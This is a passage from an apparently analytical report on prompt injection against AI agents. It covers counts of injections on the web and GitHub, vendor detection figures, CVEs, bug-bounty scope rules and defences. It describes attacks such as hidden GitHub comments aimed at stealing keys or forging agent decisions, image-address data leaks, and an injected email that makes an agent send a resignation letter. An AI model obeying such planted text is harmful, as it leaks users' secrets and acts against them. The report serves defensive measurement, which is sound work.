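The researchers sorted the injections by apparent aim. Some had several aims, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

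| Aim of the text | Injections | Share | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

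Much of the disruptive text probably comes from site owners who want to spoil the output of scrapers (programs that copy web content in bulk), although Khodayari and colleagues classed disruption as offensive. The set has only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of the 1,864 with disruptive text must also have text meant to protect data. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the injections. Visitors posting comments, who are closer to the usual picture of an attacker planting text on someone else's page, wrote 1.8%.

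The clearly dangerous categories were small. Besides the 13 attempts to obtain secrets or system prompts, 157 injections contained commands, for example to delete files or database tables. Another 48 promoted a job candidate, as did the hidden line in the CV that David C described.

To see whether the injections worked, the researchers took 100 distinct ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They supplied each page in four formats: plain text, HTML (the page's source code), the server's raw response, and a snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. They checked all 5,200 runs by hand and found that the models followed the injection in 81 (1.6%).

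Small models followed the injection most often, in 4.2% of runs across all formats and 8% on plain text. The closed models, including OpenAI's GPT models, followed it in 5 of 800 runs. Plain text was the riskiest format overall, at 3.9%, probably because it removes the clues that a passage was hidden. In six runs, the model pointed out the injected instruction but still obeyed it.

These rates may be too low, even for the models in the test. Over half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which are lines that a server sends before the page. Reducing a page to plain text removes its headers, so some models may have been counted as resisting instructions they never received. Small models often failed on the longer formats because the page didn't fit in their memory, and those failures also counted as not following the injection. The test covered only summaries, so it can't show whether an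 agent with tools would have gone on to do something harmful.

The search covered only known phrases in written text, most of them English, so it would miss unusual wording or instructions inside images. It also couldn't reach pages behind a login or detect injections shown only to AI agents. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound.

Their data can't show whether injections are becoming more common, either. They took Common Crawl pages that had injections in October 2025 and looked up older copies in the Internet Archive. Of the copies from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection, as did 93% of those from three months earlier. But this sample leaves out pages whose injections were removed before October 2025, so the share would rise even if the total number of pages with injections had stayed flat.

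### Google's repeated scans

Google found that the number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its threat intelligence teams scanned several editions of Common Crawl for familiar prompt injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the purpose of each match, and had people review the results.

Like HackerOne, Google published a percentage without the counts behind it. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of each edition, which varies between 2 and 3 billion pages. A later edition 50% larger than an earlier one could by itself produce an increase of more than 32%. A single website could also raise the count substantially by adding the same line to all its pages.

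Google's description of the injections matches what Khodayari and colleagues found. Most were pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and Google's example of these was a website author's experiment. Others tried to delete files on the user's computer, but Google thought its example was unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

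Only about 8 web pages in a million contain prompt injections, and most of those target scrapers rather than AI agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* was more dramatic, describing the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

Google sells AI agents and wants customers to trust its defences, so it has an interest in this threat. It expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more useful targets and attackers automate their work. This forecast is plausible, but the 32% figure supports it only weakly.

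### Hidden text on GitHub

GitHub may be a better place to look for serious attacks. Many software projects there now use AI agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and run commands. These agents read text that anyone with an account can write, and they often hold access keys worth stealing.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined 142.7 million GitHub items. About 95 million were issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes), covering every public one created between June and September 2026. The other 47.6 million, mostly from the preceding months, came from a partial archive that also includes comments. Nakibly and Babo both work at Radware, a security company that would presumably benefit more from finding many attacks than few.

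They tried searching a month of GitHub data for phrases typical of prompt injection, but after they set aside output from AI review tools and text by repository owners, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false alarms, such as people discussing prompt injection. So they looked instead for text inside HTML comments, which GitHub never displays but an agent reading the raw text will receive. They found hidden text in 4.9 million items. Almost all of it was harmless, such as notes to human editors.

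One language model screened these items and a stronger one checked the results, leaving 13,141. The researchers then compared the hidden text with each project's templates, the forms that GitHub copies into new issues and pull requests. In 60% of cases, all the hidden text came from a template, so the person who opened the item hadn't written it. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items individually and kept 2,281, or 16 per million items examined. A second reviewer labelled a sample of 243 without seeing the first labels.

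Only 43 of the 2,281 texts (about 2%) were attacks. The researchers counted a text as an attack if it tried to turn someone else's agent against that person's interests, however it was worded. Another 345 (15%) were defensive, for example telling a contributor's agent to identify itself. A further 374 (16%) steered what an agent wrote, often by asking an AI reviewer to use a particular language. The other 1,519 (67%) were messages from projects to their own agents. These agents use hidden comments to claim tasks and hand over work.

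The second model labelled 1,019 of the items left after the template check as attacks, but checking by hand showed that only 32 were. The model had also labelled 11 real attacks as something else. An automatic count would have been more than twenty times too high, and detection counts that security companies publish without saying how they checked them may also be too high.

The attacks were few, but they showed more planning than most of what Google found on the web. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access keys, 16 to get the agent to do the attacker a favour, and eight to forge an agent's decision. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project ran. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had read its setup first. Nineteen targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

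Some of the attackers may have been researchers. Six of the attacks would have sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a flaw is real, and several of the targeted projects have public bug bounties. Nakibly and Babo excluded tests that were clearly harmless but kept these six because the same services can receive real secrets.

The complete crawl from June to September also makes it possible to look for a trend.

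| Month (2026) | New issues and pull requests | All findings | Messages to a project's own agents | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | 18.9 million | 133 | 35 | 15 |
| July | 22.0 million | 202 | 84 | 5 |
| August | 24.8 million | 364 | 86 | 8 |
| September | 29.4 million | 452 | 297 | 4 |

Findings of all kinds rose from 7.0 per million new items in June to 15.4 in September. Nearly all of the increase came from projects writing to their own agents, so it doesn't show that prompt injection doubled. All other findings peaked in August, then returned to their June level of about 5 per million.

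The data show no clear increase in attacks. One account posted 11 of June's 15 attacks on a single day, and without those the monthly counts are 4, 5, 8 and 4. With numbers this small, though, a real doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Nakibly and Babo then tested the 43 attacks on five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, giving each model a set of fake tools and the kind of task the attack targeted. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out the injected instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried them out in eight cases (19%). After the researchers removed the HTML comments, none of the models carried out the instructions.

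Luna's result matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model. Attacks that forged a decision worked on Luna in 4 of 8 cases, while those that tried to steal secrets worked in 4 of 19.

The clean results are limited evidence of resistance because each model faced each attack only once. A model that followed such instructions 5% of the time would have about a one in nine chance of getting through all 43 without a failure. Opus also returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases and Sonnet in 16, which stopped the attacks but left the work undone.

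The study covers only hidden text, so it would miss an attack written in plain view. It also doesn't cover code or commit messages, and its coverage of comments is thin. In August 2026 the archive held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own crawl.

### Does defence explain OWASP's low count?

The web and GitHub searches don't fit well with OWASP's explanation. If strong defences were the main reason for the low incident count, there should be many failed attempts. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts to steal data among 15,387 injections, and Nakibly and Babo found 19 attempts to steal secrets among 142.7 million items. With so few attempts in public places, there would be few incidents there even if the defences were poor.

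Good defences could also reduce the number of attempts, because attackers give up on methods that aren't worth the effort. Google makes a similar cost-benefit argument but doesn't credit defences. It says these attacks used to seem exotic and difficult, and AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even after an attacker had compromised them.

There is also little sign that people on GitHub are working hard to stop these attacks. On November 10, 2026, the hidden text was still in place in 34 of the 43 attacks, in some cases months after it was posted. Eight had disappeared, but the attacker's own account had deleted seven of those, and a targeted project had removed only one. The other projects may have protected their agents in some other way, or they may not have known the text was there, since GitHub doesn't display it. If they didn't know, that would support the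 idea that many attacks go unnoticed.

The count seems to be low partly because defences work, as four of the five models resisted every attack. But a bigger reason is probably that attempts are rare, at least on the public web and GitHub.

The rate could be very different in private channels. Nakibly and Babo cite a 2026 study of CV screening by Zhang and colleagues that found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs, hundreds of times the rate of AI-directed hidden text on GitHub. A job applicant has an obvious motive, knows that software may read the document, and risks little by adding a line. Someone sending a malicious email to a company's AI assistant could have just as strong a motive, and neither study could have included that email.

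### What security companies detect

Security companies can see some of this private traffic because their products inspect what customers send to AI systems. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed in May. That implies a share of about 0.2% in March.

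Check Point took this as a sign that indirect prompt injection was becoming more common, reasoning that attacks placed in documents or aimed at agents are typically longer. It based this on the length of the texts, not their source, and a user pasting a long jailbreak into a chatbot could produce the same detection.

Several harmless changes could also raise the figure. Companies were adopting agents quickly, and an agent reading documents sends much longer prompts than a person typing questions, which gives a detector more text to flag. Check Point may have gained customers in industries that face more attacks, or updated its detection rules. Its summary doesn't say how many prompts it observed or what share of the detections people had checked.

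False alarms are a bigger problem when real attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches all of these but also flags 1% of harmless prompts. It would report about 1% of prompts as malicious, and about 99% of those reports would be wrong. Check Point's detector may be much better than that, but readers can't tell from its published figure.

Check Point sells products that block these attacks, so a rapid rise helps its business. The figure could still be right, and the CV study shows that a rate near 1% is possible when people have a reason to try. According to Check Point's report, "high-risk prompts" also doubled from 2% to 4% over a year, but these have little to do with prompt injection. They are prompts that risk exposing a company's sensitive data, often because an employee typed it in.

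### CVEs in AI products

Outsiders can check counts of CVEs more easily because they come from public records. To find flaws in AI systems, Trend Micro, another security company, searched 330,239 CVE entries, first by keyword and then with a language model. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, reports 2,130 AI CVEs in 2025, up 34.6% from 1,583 in 2024. It also reports that CVEs of all kinds rose 17.9% and that AI's share reached 4.42%, the highest on record.

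The 6,086 AI-related CVEs since 2018 are not a count of prompt injections. Just over half concern graphics chips and other hardware, including the software that runs them, where typical flaws are memory-handling errors. Prompt injection isn't one of the report's eight categories or among the ten most common types of weakness. The most common type is cross-site scripting, followed by code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's code. This ranking covers only the 664 AI-related CVEs with a recorded type.

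Some CVEs may involve prompt injection without being labeled as such. The report counted 95 CVEs in 2025 for servers that use the Model Context Protocol to connect models to tools, up from almost none before. More than 60% of the flaws in these servers let an attacker inject commands. An attacker could exploit such a flaw by planting text that gets a model to pass a harmful command to the tool, but the CVE would probably describe only the tool's failure to check the command. OWASP drew its incidents partly from public vulnerability databases, so its classifiers may have had the same difficulty identifying prompt injections.

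CVE counts also rise when people look harder for flaws. AI-related CVEs nearly tripled in 2021, from 194 to 539, and the report attributes the jump to a single audit of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Girnus and colleagues argue that the growth in 2025 was different because it was spread across many products. That makes a single audit an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out more searching overall. Trend Micro itself pays for reports of flaws in AI products through a bug bounty and sells protection against those flaws.

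The growth was fastest in newer kinds of software. CVEs in language-model tools rose from 419 to 756, and those in agents from 74 to 263. The increase is evidence that people are building and examining more agents, so prompt injection could do harm in more places, but it doesn't measure how often anyone attacks those agents.

### Comparing the trends

Most of these measures rose. AI-related CVEs grew 35% in 2025, Google's count of malicious web pages grew 32% over the following winter, and Check Point's detections grew fivefold in the spring of 2026. Valid bug-bounty reports of prompt injection had already grown 540% in the year to June 2025. Only attacks on GitHub showed no clear rise, from June to September 2026. The GitHub data deserve extra weight because the counts are published, they cover every new issue and pull request, and each finding was reviewed by hand. But they include only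 32 attacks over four months, too few to be strong evidence against a moderate rise elsewhere.

The periods barely overlap, so these trends can't be checked against each other month by month. The evidence is strongest for growth in the use of agents. Projects on GitHub wrote to their own agents five times as often per new item in September as in June, and CVEs in agents more than tripled in a year. Attacks may well follow, since there is more to attack, but the evidence that they have already increased is weaker.

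These counts can't be meaningfully added together because they measure different things. A web injection is text on a page, and a site owner can create a thousand of them by editing one template. Check Point counts prompts, Trend Micro counts flaws in products, and OWASP counts records that may describe a flaw or an event. The definitions also conflict. Khodayari and colleagues count a notice telling AI systems not to copy a page as an injection, while Nakibly and Babo would call similar text on GitHub defensive and leave it out of their count of attacks.

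The sources also overlap. Google searched editions of the same web archive as Khodayari and colleagues, so they must have found many of the same pages. If a researcher tests an attack on a GitHub project, the test could be one of Nakibly and Babo's 43 attacks, and the flaw could also appear in a bug-bounty report, a CVE, and the vulnerability records that OWASP collected. A combined total would then count the flaw four times.

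## Which prompt injection reports do vendors accept?

Each vendor decides which prompt injections count as flaws. Suppose a researcher shows that a hidden line in an email makes an assistant write a misleading summary. The report can count as valid only if the vendor accepts this as a flaw rather than treating it as feedback about the model's answers.

### A survey of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Woods and Li (2025) at the University of Edinburgh, surveyed 264 AI vendors' rules for reporting flaws. The researchers took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research company, in nine categories that included chatbots, coding assistants and model providers. To find any way an outsider could report a flaw to each vendor, they searched the main bug-bounty platforms, the web, and a database of security.txt files, in which websites publish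 a security contact. They then checked the vendor's own site.

The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the other 8% offered little more than an email address. Of the 168 vendors with some kind of policy, 48 mentioned AI flaws (18% of the full sample). Among model providers, the share was 48%.

The researchers divided the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two of them coded the same 100 units separately and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). One researcher then coded the rest. They also counted how often policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope. Some of the results were:

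| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

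The 71% for prompt injection is ten of the 14 policies that took a position. Those ten are less than 4% of the sample, and the share would move by seven percentage points if one vendor reversed its position. The 27% for jailbreaks is three of 11 policies.

Piao and colleagues also sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles. They called 46 vendors (17%) proactive because their policies clarify how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage AI reports. Another 29 just add AI products or flaws to an existing list, and eight direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. The largest group, 115 vendors (44%), was silent about AI. The remaining 103 (39%) were "restrictive", but this label is misleading, since 96 of them are the vendors with no reporting channel. Only seven had a policy that refused AI reports. (Those seven and the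 46 proactive vendors add up to more than the 48 policies that mention AI, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept reports of prompt injection. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy but fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent by prompt injection. Another 49 of these vendors host their policies on platforms such as HackerOne, which lets researchers choose a category from OWASP's list when they submit a report. HackerOne's count of prompt injections can therefore include reports to vendors that have no rule about prompt injection.

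When vendors explained why they excluded some type of AI flaw, eight wanted evidence of an effect on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five objected to attacks that didn't work consistently. Only two said they couldn't patch the flaw, although this is the best-known difficulty with prompt injection.

The researchers used archived policies to trace when the rules changed. At least 20 companies updated their AI rules in 2024, and 13 of them added AI flaws to their scope. This supports the idea that new programmes caused much of the growth in HackerOne's figures for the year to June 2025. But the timeline has at least one doubtful entry. It dates a note on "prompt injection" by Asana, a work-management software company, to 2020, more than two years before Willison named the attack. The paper cites that note as evidence that vendors responded faster to prompt injection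 than to model extraction, so this finding needs checking.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. Vendors mostly reserve these programmes for technical flaws. However, vendors may not follow their written policies for every report, and the researchers couldn't see the rules of ten private programmes.

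### What an injection has to achieve

The study's data end in August 2025, and some large vendors have changed their rules since then. OpenAI was one of the eight vendors with a separate unpaid channel, but in March 2026 it opened a paid Safety Bug Bounty for safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Under this programme, OpenAI accepts a third-party injection if the attacker's text reliably takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information.

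Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It probably accepts prompt injections that change or leak a victim's data and excludes those that only change what a model writes, which would explain why news reports about its rules appear to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections were out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two injections among Google's own examples of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

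Similarly, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of its AI assistant, normally pays nothing for an injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. A 2024 version of Microsoft's severity guide rates an injection as "critical" if it can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to "important". If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue, so the misleading email summary would not earn a bounty.

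Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 doesn't mention prompt injection. It covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and excludes problems with what a model writes, including jailbreaks. An injection that got around a permission check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would probably count as a flaw in code. It's less clear whether the policy covers an injection that caused the model to misuse a permission it already had. Anthropic runs a separate bounty for model safety, but researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to the company's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

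GitHub has the strictest rule of the five. Its bounty page for Copilot, its coding assistant, lists prompt injections as ineligible, including invisible ones in issues and repository files. For Copilot's coding agent, GitHub wants reports showing that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository or that its changes bypassed the required review. An injection could be the first step in such an attack, but GitHub would accept the report because a control failed.

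| Vendor | What the report must show | How reproducible | Reward | How the user's actions matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A victim's agent acts harmfully or leaks data | At least 50% of the time | Up to $7,500 | No rule in the announcement |
| Google | Listed harms, such as changing or leaking a victim's data | No success rate reported | Up to $20,000 | A leak must happen without the user's approval |
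| Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | A security impact on another user | Works on the latest version | Up to $8,000 in the injection category | Attacks needing extensive or unlikely actions usually earn nothing |
| Anthropic | A flaw in infrastructure or code | Working demonstration with detailed steps | No maximum in the policy | The user is responsible for edits made in auto-accept mode |
| GitHub | A failure of a security control | Working demonstration | Merchandise, not cash, for low-impact fixes | Content the user chose to give an AI tool doesn't count |

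### How often the attack must work

OpenAI is the only one of the five vendors for which the table lists a published minimum success rate, and whether a report meets it depends partly on chance. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of times it will try an attack. If it tried ten times and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would have about a 37% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 60% would have about a 17% chance of failing. More attempts would make these errors rarer but each report slower to check.

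A requirement for a "working" demonstration has the same problem and sets no threshold. A researcher might record the one attempt in 20 that succeeds, and the vendor might then try three times and fail each time. Whether the report is valid could depend on how many times the vendor's staff try the attack. The rules also differ on when the attack has to work. Microsoft requires it to work on the latest version of the product, so a model update could disqualify a report before anyone has looked at it.

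### When the user shares the responsibility

In May 2026 GitHub published a list of scenarios that it considers a "shared responsibility". The list includes prompt injection through content that the user chose to give an AI tool, because "the user decided to trust that content". GitHub applies the same reasoning when someone downloads and runs a malicious project. It does want reports of attacks that bypass a security control without requiring the user to trust malicious content.

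This reasoning works better for downloaded code than for GitHub issues, which strangers can write and an agent may read automatically. The attacks that Nakibly and Babo found were in text that GitHub doesn't display, so it seems hard to argue that the project owner decided to trust it. The owner could read the raw text of every issue before the agent does, but then the agent would save little work.

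Some agents ask the user for approval before they run a command or send a message, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes users responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. That is reasonable if the request shows clearly what will happen. But an injected instruction can produce a command that looks like part of the job, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. If a vendor rejects every report in which the user approved the action, its statistics will leave out attacks that fool both the user and the model.

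Some agents can also act without asking the user. In Claude Code's auto-accept mode, the agent can change any file in its working folder, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability, because the user turned the mode on. A report of the same injection could therefore be valid under one setting and invalid under another.

### What an accepted report earns

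Only 33 of the bounty programmes in the Edinburgh study published rewards for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 20 of them paid the same rates for AI flaws as for ordinary ones, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

OpenAI pays its maximum of $7,500 for reports that show a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and recommend how to mitigate it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google pays $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, and up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that steal sensitive data from such a product.

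Microsoft pays $250 to $8,000 for reports in the category that covers prompt injection, depending on severity and report quality. The same programme pays up to $12,000 for information disclosure and up to $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories gets the highest single award. Someone who uses an injection to steal a mailbox therefore has a reason to report it as information disclosure, and if Microsoft files the report that way, it may be left out of a count of prompt injections.

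Rewards also depend on who is invited. At an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025, Google received over 70 reports and paid over $400,000 for them, or roughly $5,700 each, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. By October 2025, Google had paid a little over $430,000 in total for AI flaws, so this event accounted for most of that sum if both figures count the same rewards. In the programme's first year, Google paid just over $50,000 for over 140 reports, or about $360 each, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. These figures cover all kinds of AI flaws, not only injections.

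Microsoft has used a similar arrangement for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that reads a company's email and documents. From February 17 to March 18, 2026, Microsoft offered a dedicated bounty for it only to participants in a hacking event. Researchers could still report flaws at other times, and some might qualify under another Microsoft programme. But the number of reports per month could jump during such an event even if the product hadn't changed.

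HackerOne's statistics probably leave out most of the reports to these five vendors. Google and Microsoft take reports through their own sites, and OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, a rival platform. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's older security programme there had rewarded 409 flaws by March 2026. Anthropic and GitHub do use HackerOne, but one's policy doesn't mention prompt injection and the other's excludes it as a category. The 540% rise in HackerOne's reports is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot.

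### Is every successful injection a vulnerability?

These rules reflect a dispute about whether every successful injection should be treated as a bug. Michael Bargury, a security researcher who writes the blog mbgsec, argued in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) that it should not. Vendors ask researchers to report injections privately and wait for a fix, but Bargury says no fix exists. He argues that when a vendor blocks one prompt, someone finds another, often on the same day, so calling the flaw "fixed" gives users a false sense of security.

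Bargury sees the weakness as a design choice. An agent that can do more for its user can also do more for an attacker who takes control of it, and each vendor decides how much of that risk to accept. Users should be able to see successful injections because they show how much risk the vendor accepted.

Bargury would treat injections like malware. When security companies find a new malicious program, they share its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file, so that others can block it. They don't privately report each one to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Bargury would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which the vendor may not be aware of and may be able to fix.

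The opposing view is that an attack's outcome matters, not its method. As Piao and colleagues describe it, a command that leaks sensitive data has exposed a vulnerability, whether it is a database query, as in SQL injection, or a prompt. Vendors' policies tend to fit this view. Data access and authorisation flaws were in scope in all 17 mentions, while four of the 14 policies that discussed prompt injection excluded it.

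An email assistant might leak a password-reset message by putting it in the address of an image. A report of this attack would describe both the injected text and how the data got out. The vendor can't block every wording, but it can stop the assistant from loading images from unknown sites. Bargury would presumably accept a report about the image loading, since it concerns the architecture, and so would someone who cares only about the outcome.

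They would disagree more about an assistant that leaks the message by sending an ordinary email. The vendor can't prevent this without removing a feature customers want. On the outcome view, the report is still valid because an attacker received someone's private data. On Bargury's view, another example adds little because anyone who understands the product already knew this could happen.

The malware comparison has limits. A hash identifies one exact file, but an attacker can reword an injection in seconds, so sharing the injection's text would protect fewer people and might help more attackers. People also usually have to run malware themselves, while an injection can arrive in an email the user never opens. And software companies fix vulnerabilities that let malware escape the limits an operating system should enforce. GitHub takes a similar approach with its coding agent, rejecting reports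 of the injection itself but accepting reports that the agent's limits failed.

The outcome view is better for deciding whether users need protection, and Bargury's for counting flaws and fixes. If 50 differently worded emails all leak data through the same image route, it makes more sense to count them as one flaw, and to count one fix when the vendor closes that route.

Some programmes already group reports in this way. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. In May 2026 it was working on a broader fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompts, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. Microsoft may not pay for a type of flaw if it is already investigating broad mitigations for it. These rules prevent vendors from paying repeatedly for one problem, but they can also make reports look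 rarer while the problem is still open.

### When a hosted AI service gets a CVE

Bounty reports are often private, so a CVE may be the only public record of a flaw. Under earlier rules, in place from 2019, a flaw in a cloud service could get a CVE only if customers or others in the industry had to act to resolve it, according to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022). A vendor that fixed a hosted assistant by itself therefore had no CVE to publish.

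Under the current rules, a flaw qualifies if it could cause significant harm, even when customers have nothing to install, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) stresses. But the rule is a recommendation, and vendors have some discretion over what counts as significant harm.

Microsoft promised in the same post to publish CVEs for all critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers had to act. Under its 2024 severity guide, an injection that steals a user's data without any action by that user is critical, so the promise would cover it. If the user has to click a link, the flaw is only "important", and Microsoft hasn't promised to publish a CVE, so the public may not hear about it.

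Vendors have a stronger reason to disclose flaws in software that people run themselves, because old copies stay vulnerable until users update them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* mentions three CVEs in an Anthropic tool that connects models to code repositories. The article mainly criticizes the three companies for paying researchers who found flaws in AI agents and then not publicizing those flaws.

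Customers can do little about a flaw in a hosted service, even when it has a CVE. In May 2026 Microsoft published an entry for a flaw in Azure DevOps, a cloud service for software teams. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, and there was no action for customers to take. Security Point Break (2026) notes that defenders in this position can only audit their logs, review their settings and trust the vendor's fix.

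Without a CVE, they may not know to do even this. A prompt injection can leave logs that look like normal use, so a security team needs to know what to search for. If the team learned from a notice that an assistant had been leaking data through image addresses, it could search the logs from before the fix for unusual addresses and find out whether anyone had stolen its data. A company that had built its own assistant could check it for the same mistake. Customers comparing two assistants would also have some record of past flaws, although a vendor that publishes more would look worse than one that publishes nothing.

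Researchers were complaining about how vendors disclose flaws before AI agents became common. Amit Yoran, who led the security company Tenable, told TechTarget that Microsoft would rush to patch cloud flaws Tenable had found, then not disclose them as critical. Tenable sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits when vendors publish more vulnerabilities. The usual objection to publishing more is that security teams already have too many entries to read. Microsoft addressed this by adding a column to its list of security updates that shows whether customers need to act, so they can filter out flaws they can't patch themselves.

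## What can vendors do about prompt injection, and how well does it work?

After accepting a report, a vendor can respond narrowly or broadly. If an email makes an assistant leak a password-reset message by putting it in the address of an image, the vendor could block that email's wording or stop the assistant from loading images from unknown sites. It could also train the model to ignore such emails, or redesign the assistant so that no email can choose its actions. The table lists seven responses, roughly in order of how much of the problem they remove.

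| Response | What it stops | What survives | Cost in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking one attack text | That wording | Any rewording | Very little |
| Closing an exfiltration route | Theft by that route | Other routes, and harm that involves no theft | Some images or links stop working |
| Filtering inputs | Many familiar attacks | Attacks the filter misses | False alarms and slower answers |
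| Training the model to resist | Most attacks like those used in training | New kinds of attack, and a small share of familiar ones | Little, by OpenAI's account |
| Requiring human approval | Actions the user can see are wrong | Actions that look right | Interruptions |
| Cutting permissions | Anything that needs the missing permission | Misuse of the remaining ones | Features that needed the permission |
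| Separating instructions from data by design | Injected text choosing the agent's actions | False information in the data | Tasks whose steps are in a document |

The order is only rough, because a narrow fix can be more reliable than a broad one. Blocking images from unknown sources reliably stops one kind of leak. Better training helps a model resist far more attacks, but some still succeed.

### Blocking one attack text

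The quickest response is a deny-list of known phrases. Ordinary software rejects any incoming content that contains one before the model reads it. David C warns against relying on this because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A deny-list also matches innocent text, as Nakibly and Babo found when they searched GitHub for typical injection phrases.

Blocking a text can still help during an attack. If someone has sent the same email to 10,000 people, a block protects everyone whose assistant hasn't opened it yet and gives the vendor time to work on a better fix. But the block also stops the researcher's original demonstration from working, so the flaw would look fixed to anyone who retested it with only the reported text.

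### Closing an exfiltration route

A vendor can also restrict what data leaves the system without changing the model, as OpenAI does with its Safe Url check. According to Blockchain News, when ChatGPT is about to pass conversation data to a third party, the user sees exactly what would be sent and has to confirm it, or the system blocks the action.

This kind of check inspects the outgoing request, so the wording of the injection doesn't matter. A simple version, such as loading images only from a list of approved sites, is ordinary code that gives the same result every time. Users lose little beyond a few images.

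Attackers can look for another way to get data out, though. An assistant that can't load unknown images may still be able to send email. Attackers can also use an approved site if they can publish pages there and see which addresses visitors request.

Some attacks can do harm without sending secrets anywhere. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. A malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the letter. A check for leaked data would probably not have stopped it, because the letter was short and went to someone the user presumably wrote to anyway.

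### Filtering what the model reads

Filters try to recognise injections in general. Many use a second model, which reads each email or web page first and removes or flags anything that looks like an attack. Like many other defences, this takes extra computing. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compares 41 defences, of which 18 rely heavily on an additional language model and five add a small trained one.

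Developers can also change how untrusted text appears in the input. "Spotlighting" marks the text as data, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after it. David C says marking can make injection harder, but the model still reads the attacker's text.

*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) tested several defences on a recent model. No attack succeeded on a selection of existing test cases, even without a defence. The researchers then built new cases by combining properties of attacks that the old tests covered poorly. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of these when the agent had no defence.

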